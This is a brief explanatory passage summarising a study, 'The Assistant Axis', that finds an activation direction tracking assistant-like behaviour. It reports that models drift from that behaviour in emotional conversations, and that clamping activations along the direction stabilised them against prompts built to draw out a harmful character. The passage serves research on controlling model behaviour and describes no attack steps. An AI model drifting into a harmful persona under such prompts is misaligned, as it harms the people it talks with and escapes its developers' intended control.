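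*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in several models' activations that tracks how closely a model is behaving like its usual helpful assistant. Models can drift away from this behaviour during emotional conversations. Keeping the activations within a fixed region along that direction made the models' behaviour more stable, including against prompts designed to draw out a harmful character. The region is like the safe range of a bodily variable, except that the researchers chose it and the model has no needs that would shift it.
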